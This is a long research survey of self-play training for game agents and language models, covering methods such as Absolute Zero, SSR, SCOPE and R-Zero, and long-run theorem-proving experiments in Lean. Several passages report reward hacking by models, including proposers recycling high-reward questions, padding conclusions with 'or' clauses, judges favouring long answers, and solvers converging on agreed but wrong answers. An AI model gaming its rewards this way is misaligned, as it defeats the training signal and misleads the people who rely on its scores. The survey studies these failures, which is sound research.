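AdA, the successor to the XLand agent, learned to improve at a new task without any further change to its weights. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added rules to the game that made objects transform. For example, when a yellow sphere came near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. Some rules could be hidden from the agent, so it had to experiment. Each trial lasted 10 to 40 seconds. The world then reset, but the agent kept its memory, so it could use its discoveries in the next trial.

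The main version of AdA learned from a pool of 25 billion single-player tasks, without opponents or population-based training. The researchers applied selection to the tasks instead, keeping an archive of those on which the agent seemed to fall furthest short of what it could achieve. A new task replaced the lowest-ranked task in the archive only if it ranked higher.

AdA's score rose with more trials on over 80% of held-out tasks from the same generator as its training tasks. On 30 hand-made tasks, its median score improved over repeated trials about as fast as trained human players' did. The human players reported lag that may have lowered their scores, so the comparison of speed is more reliable than the comparison of scores.

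AdA solved some tasks that the human players couldn't, probably because those tasks required very precise control. It failed at others that people could solve. One of these required using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in the training worlds. In early tests, human demonstrations helped with some tasks but didn't overcome the limits of what the agent had trained on.

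Bauer and colleagues also trained a version of the agent on a mixture of single-player and cooperative tasks. Pairs of copies learned to divide the work on cooperative tasks they had never seen. The only other partner tested acted at random, so the tests don't show whether the agent could cooperate with people or with agents from a separate training run, which was the difficulty in Hanabi.

### Competition or variety

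The agents that transferred best had trained on a vast range of tasks, and the results suggest that this range mattered more than competition between agents. In an XLand experiment, replacing population-based training, which copies the better agents, with a fixed set of eight agents reduced the best agent's performance by about 20%. Removing the filter that chose training tasks reduced performance by about 65%. AdA also supports this view, since it adapted to unfamiliar tasks without opponents or selection between agents. It did much worse when Bauer and colleagues drew its training tasks at random instead of selecting them, and it did better with a pool of 25 billion tasks than with one of 200 million.

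Competition may still be useful. XLand's filters increasingly selected competitive games and stronger opponents as training went on, which suggests that opponents were a good source of suitably hard problems. Bauer and colleagues found that simple worlds can limit what larger networks gain, and suggest that worlds with several agents may help remove that limit. To settle the question, researchers would need to train the same agent in the same range of worlds with and without opponents, using equal computing power, which neither project did.

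XLand's agent and AdA mostly transferred their skills to new combinations of familiar things. Their clearest failures involved situations that were rare or absent in the training worlds, such as the chasm and the object used as a tool. The more recent driving policy of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) has more practical value because it handled roads and traffic from outside its own simulator, but its new tasks were all driving. When researchers compared AdA's general skills directly with people's, it learned at about the human pace in short tasks with coloured objects, which shows real transfer but not superhuman ability across a wide range of tasks.

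## Language models that learn by playing against themselves

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. People can put almost any task into words, so a language model that improved by self-play wouldn't be confined to one game, unlike AlphaZero's chess network, which could only play chess.

The first difference from Go is the starting point. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves because even those eventually finish a game. A language model with random weights would write gibberish and never pose or solve a problem, so the experiments below all start from models that have already learned from a huge amount of human text. Researchers who say their method uses "zero data" mean that people supplied no examples for the self-play stage.

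The model also needs a verifier to decide whether an answer is right. In Go, the rules determine who won. For text, the verifier might be a proof checker, a set of software tests or another language model. If the verifier makes mistakes, training can lead to reward hacking, where the model raises its score without getting better at the intended task.

Researchers have used two designs. In a contest, two copies of a model play a game that one wins and the other loses, so the minimax theorem applies. In proposer-and-solver training, one role sets problems and the other attempts them. The proposer usually gets the most reward for problems that the solver solves only some of the time and none for impossible ones, so the game isn't zero-sum and has no minimax guarantee. Both designs normally train one or two models by updating their weights, as in AlphaZero, instead of keeping a population of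 models and removing the losers.

### Contests between copies

*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes training language models on a word game called Adversarial Taboo. The attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it unknowingly. The defender tries to work out the word and can announce a guess, winning if it is right and losing if it is wrong. A simple program can determine the winner by checking the defender's messages for the word. The experiments used two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and a list of 50,000 common words. The models couldn't reliably follow the rules, so they first learned to imitate games played by the stronger GPT-4. Their scores on reasoning tests then rose over three rounds of self-play.

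Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, left out the imitation stage and trained models on tic-tac-toe, the three-card game Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. On each turn, the model writes out its reasoning and then its move. It receives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, only at the end. One network plays both sides, which may have unequal chances, so the training compares each result R with b, the recent average for that side of that game:

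advantage = R − b

Training subtracts the player's recent average score from each result. If the first player in tic-tac-toe has lately averaged 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 instead of 1, and a loss as −1.4 instead of −1. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning.

Qwen3-4B-Base has 4 billion parameters and had not yet been trained to follow instructions. After training on Kuhn poker alone, its average score on eight benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) rose from 34.0% to 43.4%. The average gain was about 9.7 percentage points on the six mathematics benchmarks and 8.5 on the two that test science and general knowledge. Training on all three games raised the overall average slightly further. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning game records from a model with 32 billion parameters.

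| Starting model | Before | After imitating game records | After self-play on three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Liu and colleagues explain why a card game might help with mathematics by pointing to three habits of reasoning: working through cases one by one, calculating expected values, and spotting patterns. They used another language model to look for these habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, while expected-value calculation appeared in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions. These figures fit the explanation but don't establish it, because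 working through cases is common in mathematics anyway.

Self-play may also have taught the base models the simpler skill of giving a well-formed answer. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, fewer than the 24.5% won by a program that chose moves at random. Many of the model's moves were presumably invalid. An ordinary instruction-tuned model, with no self-play, won 57.6% of its matches against Gemini across six games, almost as many as the self-play model's 59.5%. The benchmark gains were also much smaller for models that had already had further training before self-play. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, already a strong reasoner, gained 1.4 points, or about 2% of its starting score.

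The choice of opponent mattered. Training against random play didn't help, and training against a fixed Gemini model helped at first but levelled off, as Pollack and Blair had found with fixed opponents in backgammon. Throughout training, the self-play model won between 50% and 53% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the challenge kept pace with the learner. The benchmark scores are better evidence of improvement, because a model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games against a near copy.

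### Setting and solving problems with an exact check

A program can check an answer to a coding problem by running it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a training loop on this, with one model in both roles. A typical round goes as follows:

1. As proposer, the model reads a few of its earlier problems and writes a different one, consisting of a short program and an input. For example, the program might double the largest number in a list, with the list 3, 8, 5 as input.
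2. Python runs the program and records the output, 16. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs when run twice.
3. The system hides one part of the problem. The solver may have to predict the output from the program and input, or find an input that produces the output. In a third kind of task, it has to write a program from a description and some examples.
4. As solver, the model attempts the problem several times, and Python checks each answer. When the task is to find an input, any list whose largest number is 8 counts as correct.
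5. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns 1 − s when s is between 0 and 1, and nothing when s is exactly 0 or 1.
6. Training updates the model's weights using the rewards from both roles, and the new problem joins the collection.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the proposer earns 0.75, and if seven succeed, it earns 0.125. As long as at least one attempt succeeds, the proposer's reward and the solver's average reward add up to 1, so they are in direct competition. If none succeeds, both get nothing. This exception keeps the proposer from setting impossible problems, and it is also what makes the game non-zero-sum. (The full system also gives penalties for wrong answers and bad formatting.)

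The self-play loop started from a single program that returns its input unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, improved its average score from 56.6% to 61.6% on three coding benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics benchmarks. The model practised only on code, so the mathematics gain is transfer from coding. The average of the two scores rose more in larger models, by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

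The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4% overall, 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. But several models trained specifically on mathematics problems still did better in mathematics. The gain looks smaller if the baseline is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ordinary instruction-tuned model from the same Qwen family, which scored 46.7% overall. With Llama-3.1-8B, Zhao and colleagues gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 from training on human-written problems.

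### Breaking and repairing real software

A model that practises only with a Python interpreter can learn what its own programs do, but not what people know. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) give the example of a person with only an interpreter, who might master every detail of the language without ever learning what real software projects contain. Their method, SSR, therefore uses real projects.

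In SSR, a model explores a project, works out how to run its tests, inserts a bug and weakens the tests so that they no longer detect it. Automatic checks confirm that tests which used to pass now fail, and that every changed file contributes to the bug. The same model then tries to repair the project. Instead of a written description of the bug, it receives the test changes in reverse, which specify what the repaired software must do. A repair earns 1 if all the original tests pass and −1 otherwise. The reward for writing a bug is

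- −1 if the bug fails the checks
- −0.8 if all repair attempts succeed or all fail
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise, where s is the share of attempts that succeed

The reward for a bug is 0.775 if the model repairs it in one of eight attempts, and 0.1 if it repairs it in four. Failed repairs also become new bugs for the model to fix, and these are more like the mistakes programmers make.

Wei and colleagues applied SSR to a Meta coding model with 32 billion parameters that had not yet had reinforcement learning. The share of problems it solved rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731. A comparison model trained on the same projects, but with issue descriptions and tests supplied by people, scored lower throughout training. SSR's improvement carried over to the benchmarks' ordinary-language issue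 descriptions, even though its training tasks included none.

SSR still depends on human work. Its tests come from the original projects, so people wrote much of the verifier. In the best version, the model also reversed past changes from a project's history, which records bugs that people fixed. When simply told to insert a bug, it mostly made trivial one-line changes.

Self-play helped here, but the competitive part of the reward, which scored bugs by how hard they were to repair, made almost no difference. A version that rewarded every valid bug equally did nearly as well, probably because a success rate from a handful of attempts is too noisy to teach the model much about difficulty. Training only on repairs of bugs from earlier runs did worse than the full method. Wei and colleagues credit the full method's fresh supply of bugs, but the model trained only on repairs also got no practice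 writing bugs.

### Proving theorems

The strictest verifier in these experiments is Lean, a computer language for mathematics whose core program checks every step of a proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's combination of a neural network and tree search to Lean proofs. Its 3-billion-parameter network suggests the next step, estimates how much work remains, and learns from the proofs Lean accepts.

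Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, explain why AlphaProof could not fully copy AlphaZero. Every chess game begins from the same position, and self-play can reach all the others from there. Mathematics has no such starting position, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of problems. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into roughly 80 million Lean statements. One problem can yield many different statements, and even a wrong translation is useful because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove it.

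Generated problems also help when AlphaProof gets stuck on a hard problem. A generator writes many variants of it, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trains on them before returning to the original. On two sets of competition problems kept out of training, this raised the share solved by 15 percentage points compared with 12 hours of search on one TPU chip. The method takes hundreds of TPU-days per problem. Like POET's walkers, AlphaProof benefits from learning related tasks first, and it does so without an opponent.

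At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest. Together with a separate geometry program, it earned enough points for a silver medal, though it took days of computation. Hubert and colleagues had first trained its network on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical text, and then on 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs.

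### When no exact check exists

No program can check an essay or a travel plan the way Lean checks a proof. Two methods from May 2026 are meant to extend self-play to such tasks without using a stronger model as a judge during training.

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) trains two models, a Challenger and a Solver, and keeps a third fixed as the judge. All three start as copies of the same model. The Challenger reads a Wikipedia document and sets a task based on it, such as a long question or a summary. The judge uses the document to write a list of criteria, for instance that the answer must give a certain date or amount. The Solver has to search for the information without being given the document, and the judge scores its answers against the criteria. The Challenger's reward for difficulty is highest when the Solver's average score is 0.5, and falls to 40% of the maximum when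 the average is 0.8.

A judge can be useful even if it is no more able than the Solver was at the start, because it has the document. Human knowledge enters through Wikipedia, both in the answers the Solver finds and in the criteria used to judge them. The quality of the criteria mattered more than the grading. The average benchmark score fell by 2.8 points when a smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, wrote the criteria, but changing the size of the grader moved it by at most 0.7 points.

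Kwan and colleagues tested three models on eight benchmarks of research, planning, advice and writing. They compared three rounds of self-play to training on about 9,000 prompts that other researchers had collected.

| Starting model | Before | After training on collected prompts | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

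A more recent OpenAI model graded the final answers, so the gains don't depend only on the training judge's grades. Some of the gains came from learning to use the search tool, which the models did during the first round. For Qwen2.5-7B, that round accounted for 6.5 of the 10.4 points gained. Scores on seven sets of short factual questions also rose, by 7.8 to 13.8 points.

Training the problem-setter helped, unlike in SSR. When Kwan and colleagues froze Qwen3-8B's Challenger after the first round, its tasks became too easy, and the Solver gained only 0.8 points over the next two rounds, compared with 3.4 when both kept learning. The method also needed safeguards against reward hacking, including a penalty for long answers, because the judge tended to favour them.

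Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, dispense with the judge altogether. A Proposer writes a request together with a hint, and a Generator answers once without the hint and once with it. The system then measures how much the hint changes the probability that the Generator gives to its first answer:

δ = average over the words of [log p(word without hint) − log p(word with hint)]

If the average log probability falls from −0.50 to −0.55 when the Generator reads the hint, δ is 0.05. The Proposer earns more for a larger δ, so it should learn to propose requests that the Generator handles badly and hints that supply what is missing. The Generator then learns to prefer its hinted answers to its unhinted ones. Huang and colleagues train it only on the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, because they expect hints with very large effects to give the answer away or make training unstable.

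This signal measures change rather than quality, since a misleading hint can also make the first answer less probable. The system never checks which answer is better. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealised version, but the proof assumes that the hinted answer is better in most of the pairs that training keeps.

G-Zero's gains were small. After two rounds, the average over seven measures rose from 33.95% to 35.43% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77% to 43.90% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four of the seven measures are different scores on the same instruction-following test. The best single result for Qwen was a rise from 7.2% to 12.4% on a 2025 mathematics competition, or about one and a half more problems out of 30. R-Zero, an earlier proposer-and-solver method that treats the solver's most common answer as correct, did better than G-Zero on mathematics with Qwen but lowered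 the overall average of both models.

G-Zero uses less outside information than SCOPE because it has neither documents nor a judge. But people still wrote the Proposer's instructions, which list the kinds of request to produce and set the share of mathematics or logic requests at only about one in six. SCOPE's larger gains are consistent with source documents being useful, but the comparison is rough because the two methods were tested on different benchmarks and mostly with different models.

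### How the gains compare with Go

The Elo formula allows a rough comparison between these results and AlphaGo Zero's. If each benchmark question counts as a game against a fixed opponent, SPIRAL's improvement of Qwen3-4B-Base from 34.0% to 44.5% equals about 77 Elo points. By the same measure, Absolute Zero's largest model gained about 93 points and SPIRAL's DeepSeek model about 10. This conversion somewhat understates the improvement because it ignores differences in difficulty between questions. But AlphaGo Zero gained thousands of points in going from random play to surpassing the human champion.

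Language models start with far more knowledge than a novice at Go, so a fairer comparison is between self-play and training on human examples. In Go, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, which had learned partly from human games, by 100 games to none. Among language models, Absolute Zero led the best model trained on human-written problems by 1.8 points, equivalent to about 13 Elo points, and SCOPE performed about as well as training on collected prompts.

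The language-model runs were also short. SPIRAL trained for 400 steps of 128 samples each, about 51,000 samples in total, whereas AlphaGo Zero's first run used 4.9 million games. Longer training might widen the lead, unless progress levels off or collapses first.

SPIRAL, Absolute Zero and SSR also lack a search like the one that gave AlphaGo Zero's network better moves to learn from, so they mostly make a model more likely to repeat what already worked in some of its own attempts. AlphaProof, which has both a powerful search and an exact verifier, came closest of these systems to the best human performance in its field, but it needed a million human-written problems to start.

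## What happens when language-model self-play runs for longer

Language models that train on problems they write themselves usually improve in the first few rounds. Open-ended growth would require improvement over hundreds of rounds, but several systems stopped improving or got worse after about three.

### An early peak

R-Zero, a proposer-and-solver method from 2025, is a well-documented case. Two copies of a model take turns training. The proposer writes a mathematics question, and the solver answers it several times. Nobody checks the answers. The method treats the most common answer as correct, and if s is the share of attempts that give it, the proposer earns

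min(s, 1 − s) − penalty for repetition

The first term is highest when half the solver's attempts agree, and the penalty grows with the share of similarly worded questions in the same batch. The solver then trains to give the majority answer.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tracked R-Zero over five rounds on two Qwen3 base models and compared it with the paper's own modified method. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

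| Model size | Method | Start | After three rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | R-Zero | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| 4 billion parameters | R-Diverse | 42.6 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| 8 billion parameters | R-Zero | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 |
| 8 billion parameters | R-Diverse | 49.2 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

With R-Zero, the smaller model lost nearly all of its gain, while the larger one lost less than a third. On a broader average that includes general reasoning, the larger model finished at 39.2, slightly above its score of 38.7 after three rounds. Li and colleagues describe R-Zero as collapsing, which fits the smaller model better than the larger one.

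They trace the decline to a "diversity illusion". R-Zero's repetition penalty fell during training, which suggested that the questions were becoming more varied. But when GPT-4o compared new questions with the most similar ones from earlier rounds, the share it judged equivalent rose from 71% to 84%. The penalty didn't detect this, partly because it covered only the current batch, so the proposer could return to questions that had earned a high reward in earlier rounds. It also measured only similarity of wording, and a puzzle about chickens and rabbits shares few words with one about cars and wheels, even if the same equations solve both. This is reward hacking by the proposer, because its questions kept scoring well while the solver learned less and less from them.

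R-Diverse uses a second language model to turn each question into a short program that solves it, then compares the programs instead of the questions' wording. It also penalises questions that resemble those from any earlier round and mixes old questions into the solver's training. The smaller model finished at 52.6 with both the program comparison and the memory of earlier rounds, 50.5 without the program comparison, and 49.6 without the memory. The questions also became harder. The first-round solver answered 55% of first-round questions correctly, but only 41% of fifth-round ones.

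R-Zero's decline was therefore avoidable, at least for a while. But five rounds of R-Diverse amount to only 25 training steps for the proposer and 75 for the solver. The smaller model's gains also slowed, from 8.1 points over the first three rounds to 1.9 over the next two. GPT-4o still classified 53% of the last round's questions as equivalent to earlier ones.

Other methods level off at a similar point. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports that one self-training method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 37.1 to 40.3 by the third round, and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds added little or lowered the scores.

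In *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model invents tasks that require calling software tools, such as booking a flight, and another learns to solve them. The smaller models peaked around the third round, but the largest, with 3 billion parameters, was still improving after five. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that larger models take longer to reach their limit. But the largest model may just have been learning more slowly, since it gained only 4.5 points in the main three-round experiment, compared with 23.0 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

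### Two hundred rounds of theorem proving

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for much longer, using 3,323 theorems in the proof language Lean. The theorems came from a public collection of school to undergraduate mathematics problems that software had translated into Lean. Bailey and colleagues removed the theorems that existing provers could easily prove, and used a prover and a language model to find and remove statements that the translation had made false.

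All the roles began as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that could already write Lean proofs. Besides a solver and a proposer, the method has a guide, which judges the proposer's problems. A round goes as follows:

1. For each target theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer writes a related but simpler problem.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new problem, and Lean checks the proofs.
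3. The guide scores each new problem for its relevance to the target and the clarity of its statement.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for problems that it solved in at most half of its attempts. The proposer trains on the rewards for its problems.

The proposer's reward is the product of two terms:

reward = R_solve × R_guide

If s is the share of attempts that succeed, R_solve is 1 − s. It is 0 if no attempt succeeds or if s is in the top 30% for that round. For the second term, the guide rates relevance from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 1 if the problem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise:

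R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

This term can't fall below 0, and it is 0 if complexity is 3 or 4. Suppose the solver proves a problem in two of its eight attempts, and the guide gives it a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundancy. R_solve is then 0.75, R_guide is 6, and the reward is 4.5 before rescaling. A problem with a tangled conclusion and a complexity of 3 would earn nothing, even if its difficulty suited the solver well.

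Bailey and colleagues mainly measured the cumulative solve rate, the share of targets that the solver had proved at least once since the run began. To estimate where it would level off, they fitted the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the number of texts the model has generated, which stands in for computing power. R₀ is the initial solve rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the value of C at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how quickly the curve approaches the ceiling.

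The fitted ceiling was 67.1%, which Bailey and colleagues report is 7% higher than the ceiling for the best ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets. Self-play passed that lower ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. The estimate is fairly stable, with a standard deviation of 1.1% across fits to random halves of the data. But the formula assumes that a ceiling exists, so a good fit isn't independent evidence for one. If the estimate is right, about a third of the targets would stay unproved however long the run continued. Some of them may be unprovable, since the filters probably missed some false statements.

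Self-play proved almost 10%, or about 130, of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved. The comparison somewhat favours self-play, which had 8 million generations while ordinary reinforcement learning had 4 million. A second run of ordinary reinforcement learning would probably also have proved some theorems that the first had missed.

Without the guide, the proposer found another way to hack its reward. After about 4 million generations, it began writing long conclusions with many clauses joined by "or". These eventually appeared in more than 80% of its problems, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the normal length. "A or B or C" is true if any one part is true, so adding clauses is presumably an easy way to make a problem confusing but still provable. The solver had more solvable problems to practise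 on than in the guided run, but the fitted ceiling fell to 65.5%.

That drop of 1.6 points is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the fit, although the guided version was ahead throughout training. Showing the proposer the unsolved targets seems to have mattered more. When the proposer had to invent theorems with neither a target nor a guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

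The method also depended on people more than the name "self-guided" suggests. The targets came from human mathematics. During a long trial run, the researchers read the generated problems, noted their flaws and told the guide to mark down problems with those flaws. Its final instructions include a penalty for conclusions with many "or" clauses. The guide didn't learn during self-play, and Bailey and colleagues expect the hardest problems to require one that does.

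Two further tests show that the proposer and solver each depend on the other to keep changing. When the proposer was frozen, self-play still beat ordinary reinforcement learning, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it was given and had less and less to learn from. When the solver used a different learning rule, its attempts became so similar that it solved most problems either every time or never. The proposer then earned almost no reward and couldn't learn, and self-play lost its advantage.

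After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the target theorems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, which is nearly 100 times larger. The larger model had four attempts at each theorem, about 13,000 in total, and didn't train on these theorems during the comparison. The smaller model had about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and trained on its successes. Each theorem it proved still counted even if it could no longer prove it later. It overtook the larger model after 6.3 million generations.

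This result shows that long training on a fixed list of problems can make up for a model's smaller size on that list. Researchers would have to give both models the same number of attempts at new theorems to show that the smaller one is the better prover. The smaller model did improve during the run, since the share of targets it could prove within eight attempts rose steadily. But it also trained on those targets, so the increase isn't evidence that the improvement transfers to new theorems.

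### What keeps a loop from collapsing

Even with a bad proposer, the solver in Bailey and colleagues' experiment couldn't learn false proofs, because Lean rejected them. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a training loop lacks that protection. They separated the choice of which problems enter training from the choice of which answers earn a reward.

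Pu and colleagues mainly used the task from Absolute Zero in which the solver predicts the output of a Python program written by the proposer. A filter, or "gate", admits a program only if it runs without errors and gives the same output twice. They ran a 4-billion-parameter model with the gate on and off, and varied the rewards. The solver was rewarded either for matching Python's output or for agreeing with its own other attempts. In the second case, an answer given in 12 of 16 attempts earned 0.75, whether or not it was right. The proposer earned more when the solver was wrong, as judged by either Python's output or the output the proposer had claimed.

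The experiment was repeated in an artificial language with 15 operators, where every valid program produces a single whole number. The table shows accuracy after training. Accuracy before training was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the artificial language.

| Gate | Proposer judged by | Solver rewarded for | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
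| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Its own claim | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

The solver learned under every reward tested as long as the gate was on. Turning the gate off cut accuracy in Python to almost zero, even when both rewards depended on the true output. The proposer had begun writing programs whose output could change from run to run, so the recorded answer depended partly on chance. When the solver was rewarded for agreement among its attempts, it learned to give the same answer whether or not it was correct, and within about 200 steps its attempts agreed almost perfectly and were almost always wrong.

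Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough to keep training stable and that no reward is enough without one. Results from the artificial language complicate the second claim, because solvers rewarded for the true output stayed near their starting level without a gate. They explain that this language can't produce the ambiguous programs that a gate would otherwise remove. If so, a stable loop needs unambiguous problems, whether a filter or the task itself ensures them.

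They also report a paradox in Python without a gate, where a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster when the true output determined the proposer's reward. They attribute this to the proposer writing cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts agree more easily. But in the artificial language, the same pairing finished with an accuracy of 0.38, compared with 0.18 when the proposer relied on its own claims. The paradox may therefore be specific to the Python task.

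Small leaks in the gate were hard to notice because they barely changed accuracy, which fell from 0.674 to 0.668 when the gate admitted 5% of the faulty programs. But the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 0.651 when the gate admitted 20% of the faulty programs, but only 0.004 when it admitted 40%. Even then, a broader average over several tests was slightly above its starting level, so a researcher who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

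Progress stopped even with a perfect gate. When both rewards depended on the true output, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems. It then improved more slowly by reusing old problems, and stopped improving at around step 440. Late in training with a strict gate, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the training pool. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to the difficulty of finding problems at the right level for the solver, not to the gate.

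These results suggest that R-Zero may also have declined because its solver trained on unchecked majority answers, which could have reinforced its mistakes. But R-Diverse also trained on majority answers and still improved for five rounds. Repetition therefore seems to have been the more immediate problem in that experiment, though wrong answers could still accumulate in a longer one.

### Whether a closed loop can learn anything new

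If a model writes the questions, answers and grades it trains on, all of them come from knowledge already in its weights. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, ask how this training can improve the model at all. In Claude Shannon's theory, information reduces uncertainty, and transforming data from a fixed source can't add information about anything outside that source, so by this measure a completely closed loop creates no new information.

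However, Shannon's measure ignores how much computation it takes to work something out. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is easy, but finding the factors of 8,633 is harder. Nobody has a practical way to factor suitably chosen numbers with many hundreds of digits on ordinary computers. The product completely determines its prime factors, so someone with unlimited time would learn nothing new from being given them, but anyone with limited time can still learn something useful.

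Liu and colleagues make the point with a one-way permutation. This is a function f that rearranges the set of all strings of n bits, turning a random string X into Y = f(X). Computing f is fast, but reversing it is practically impossible. Although X and Y determine each other, an observer with limited computing time faces more uncertainty in one direction:

H(X given Y) − H(Y given X) ≥ c log n

Here H is the uncertainty that remains for this observer, and c is a constant. A proposer can choose X, compute Y from it, and then give the solver the task of finding X, so the proposer has the answer to a problem it couldn't have solved itself. Absolute Zero uses the same asymmetry when it requires the solver to find an input that produces a given output.

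The example proves that one direction can be harder than the other, but not that practice makes the harder direction easier. No efficient solver can learn to reverse a true one-way function, so it would learn nothing from a proposer that set such problems. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training helps only if the harder direction contains patterns the solver can learn.

To measure those patterns, they use epiplexity, a recent measure of how much structure a learner with limited resources can extract from data. Among all the models within a given budget, it takes the one that minimises

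length of the model's description + average of log(1 / probability it gives the data)

For the best model, the first part is the learnable information and the second is what still looks random. A page of zeros contains very little of either, while a page of coin flips contains a lot of randomness and nothing to learn. Both parts depend on the budget, because data that looks random to a weak model may contain a pattern that a stronger one can learn.

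From this, Liu and colleagues derive three conditions for lasting improvement:

- Setting and checking problems must be easier than solving them, and the solver's gains must also improve the proposer and verifier.
- The model's capacity must grow, through more parameters or more computation per problem.
- The system must look for outside information that suits its current abilities.

Their experiments don't test whether meeting these conditions keeps a model improving. In the most relevant one, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model for nine rounds with Absolute Zero's method and estimated the learnable information in each round's problems. The solver's reward rose on all three kinds of task, and on finding inputs it rose from 0.15 to 0.94, but the learnable information fluctuated without a steady upward trend.

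This is some evidence that a rising reward doesn't guarantee richer problems, but the fluctuations may come partly from the measurement. For tasks that required inferring a program from examples, the estimate was about 76,000 bits in five rounds and between 459,000 and 474,000 in the other four. The calculation uses whichever pass through the training data gives the best overall score. Switching from one pass to another could cause a large jump even if the problems had hardly changed. Liu and colleagues warn that the measure is new and can't replace accuracy on real tasks.

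### Engineering faults or a basic limit

AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go by working out the consequences of the rules, so a lack of new Shannon information doesn't by itself prevent large gains. But Go self-play also corrects mistakes in a way that many language-model loops do not. The rules determine who won every game, and since one side's win is the other's loss, two copies can't both earn a reward by agreeing on a mistake. The opponent's moves supply the difficulty, so no proposer has to invent clear and useful problems. Even so, self-play corrects mistakes only in positions that come up in training, which is how KataGo remained vulnerable to the ring attack.

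In *Position* (2026), the slides for a talk on their paper, Liu and colleagues label language-model training of this kind "Not Real Self-Play". They point out that it isn't zero-sum, say it has no Nash equilibrium, and compare it to an automatic curriculum. The claim about Nash equilibria goes too far, since games that aren't zero-sum can also have them, but the method does lack the minimax guarantee.

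Go also allows one network to learn both sides. In Tool-R0, giving the proposer and solver the same weights cut the average score from 47.8 to 30.4. Acikgoz and colleagues argue that the roles' different goals interfere with each other and that open-ended tasks require separate weights. But Pu and colleagues used one model for both roles in their stable runs, so self-play with language models doesn't always require separate weights.

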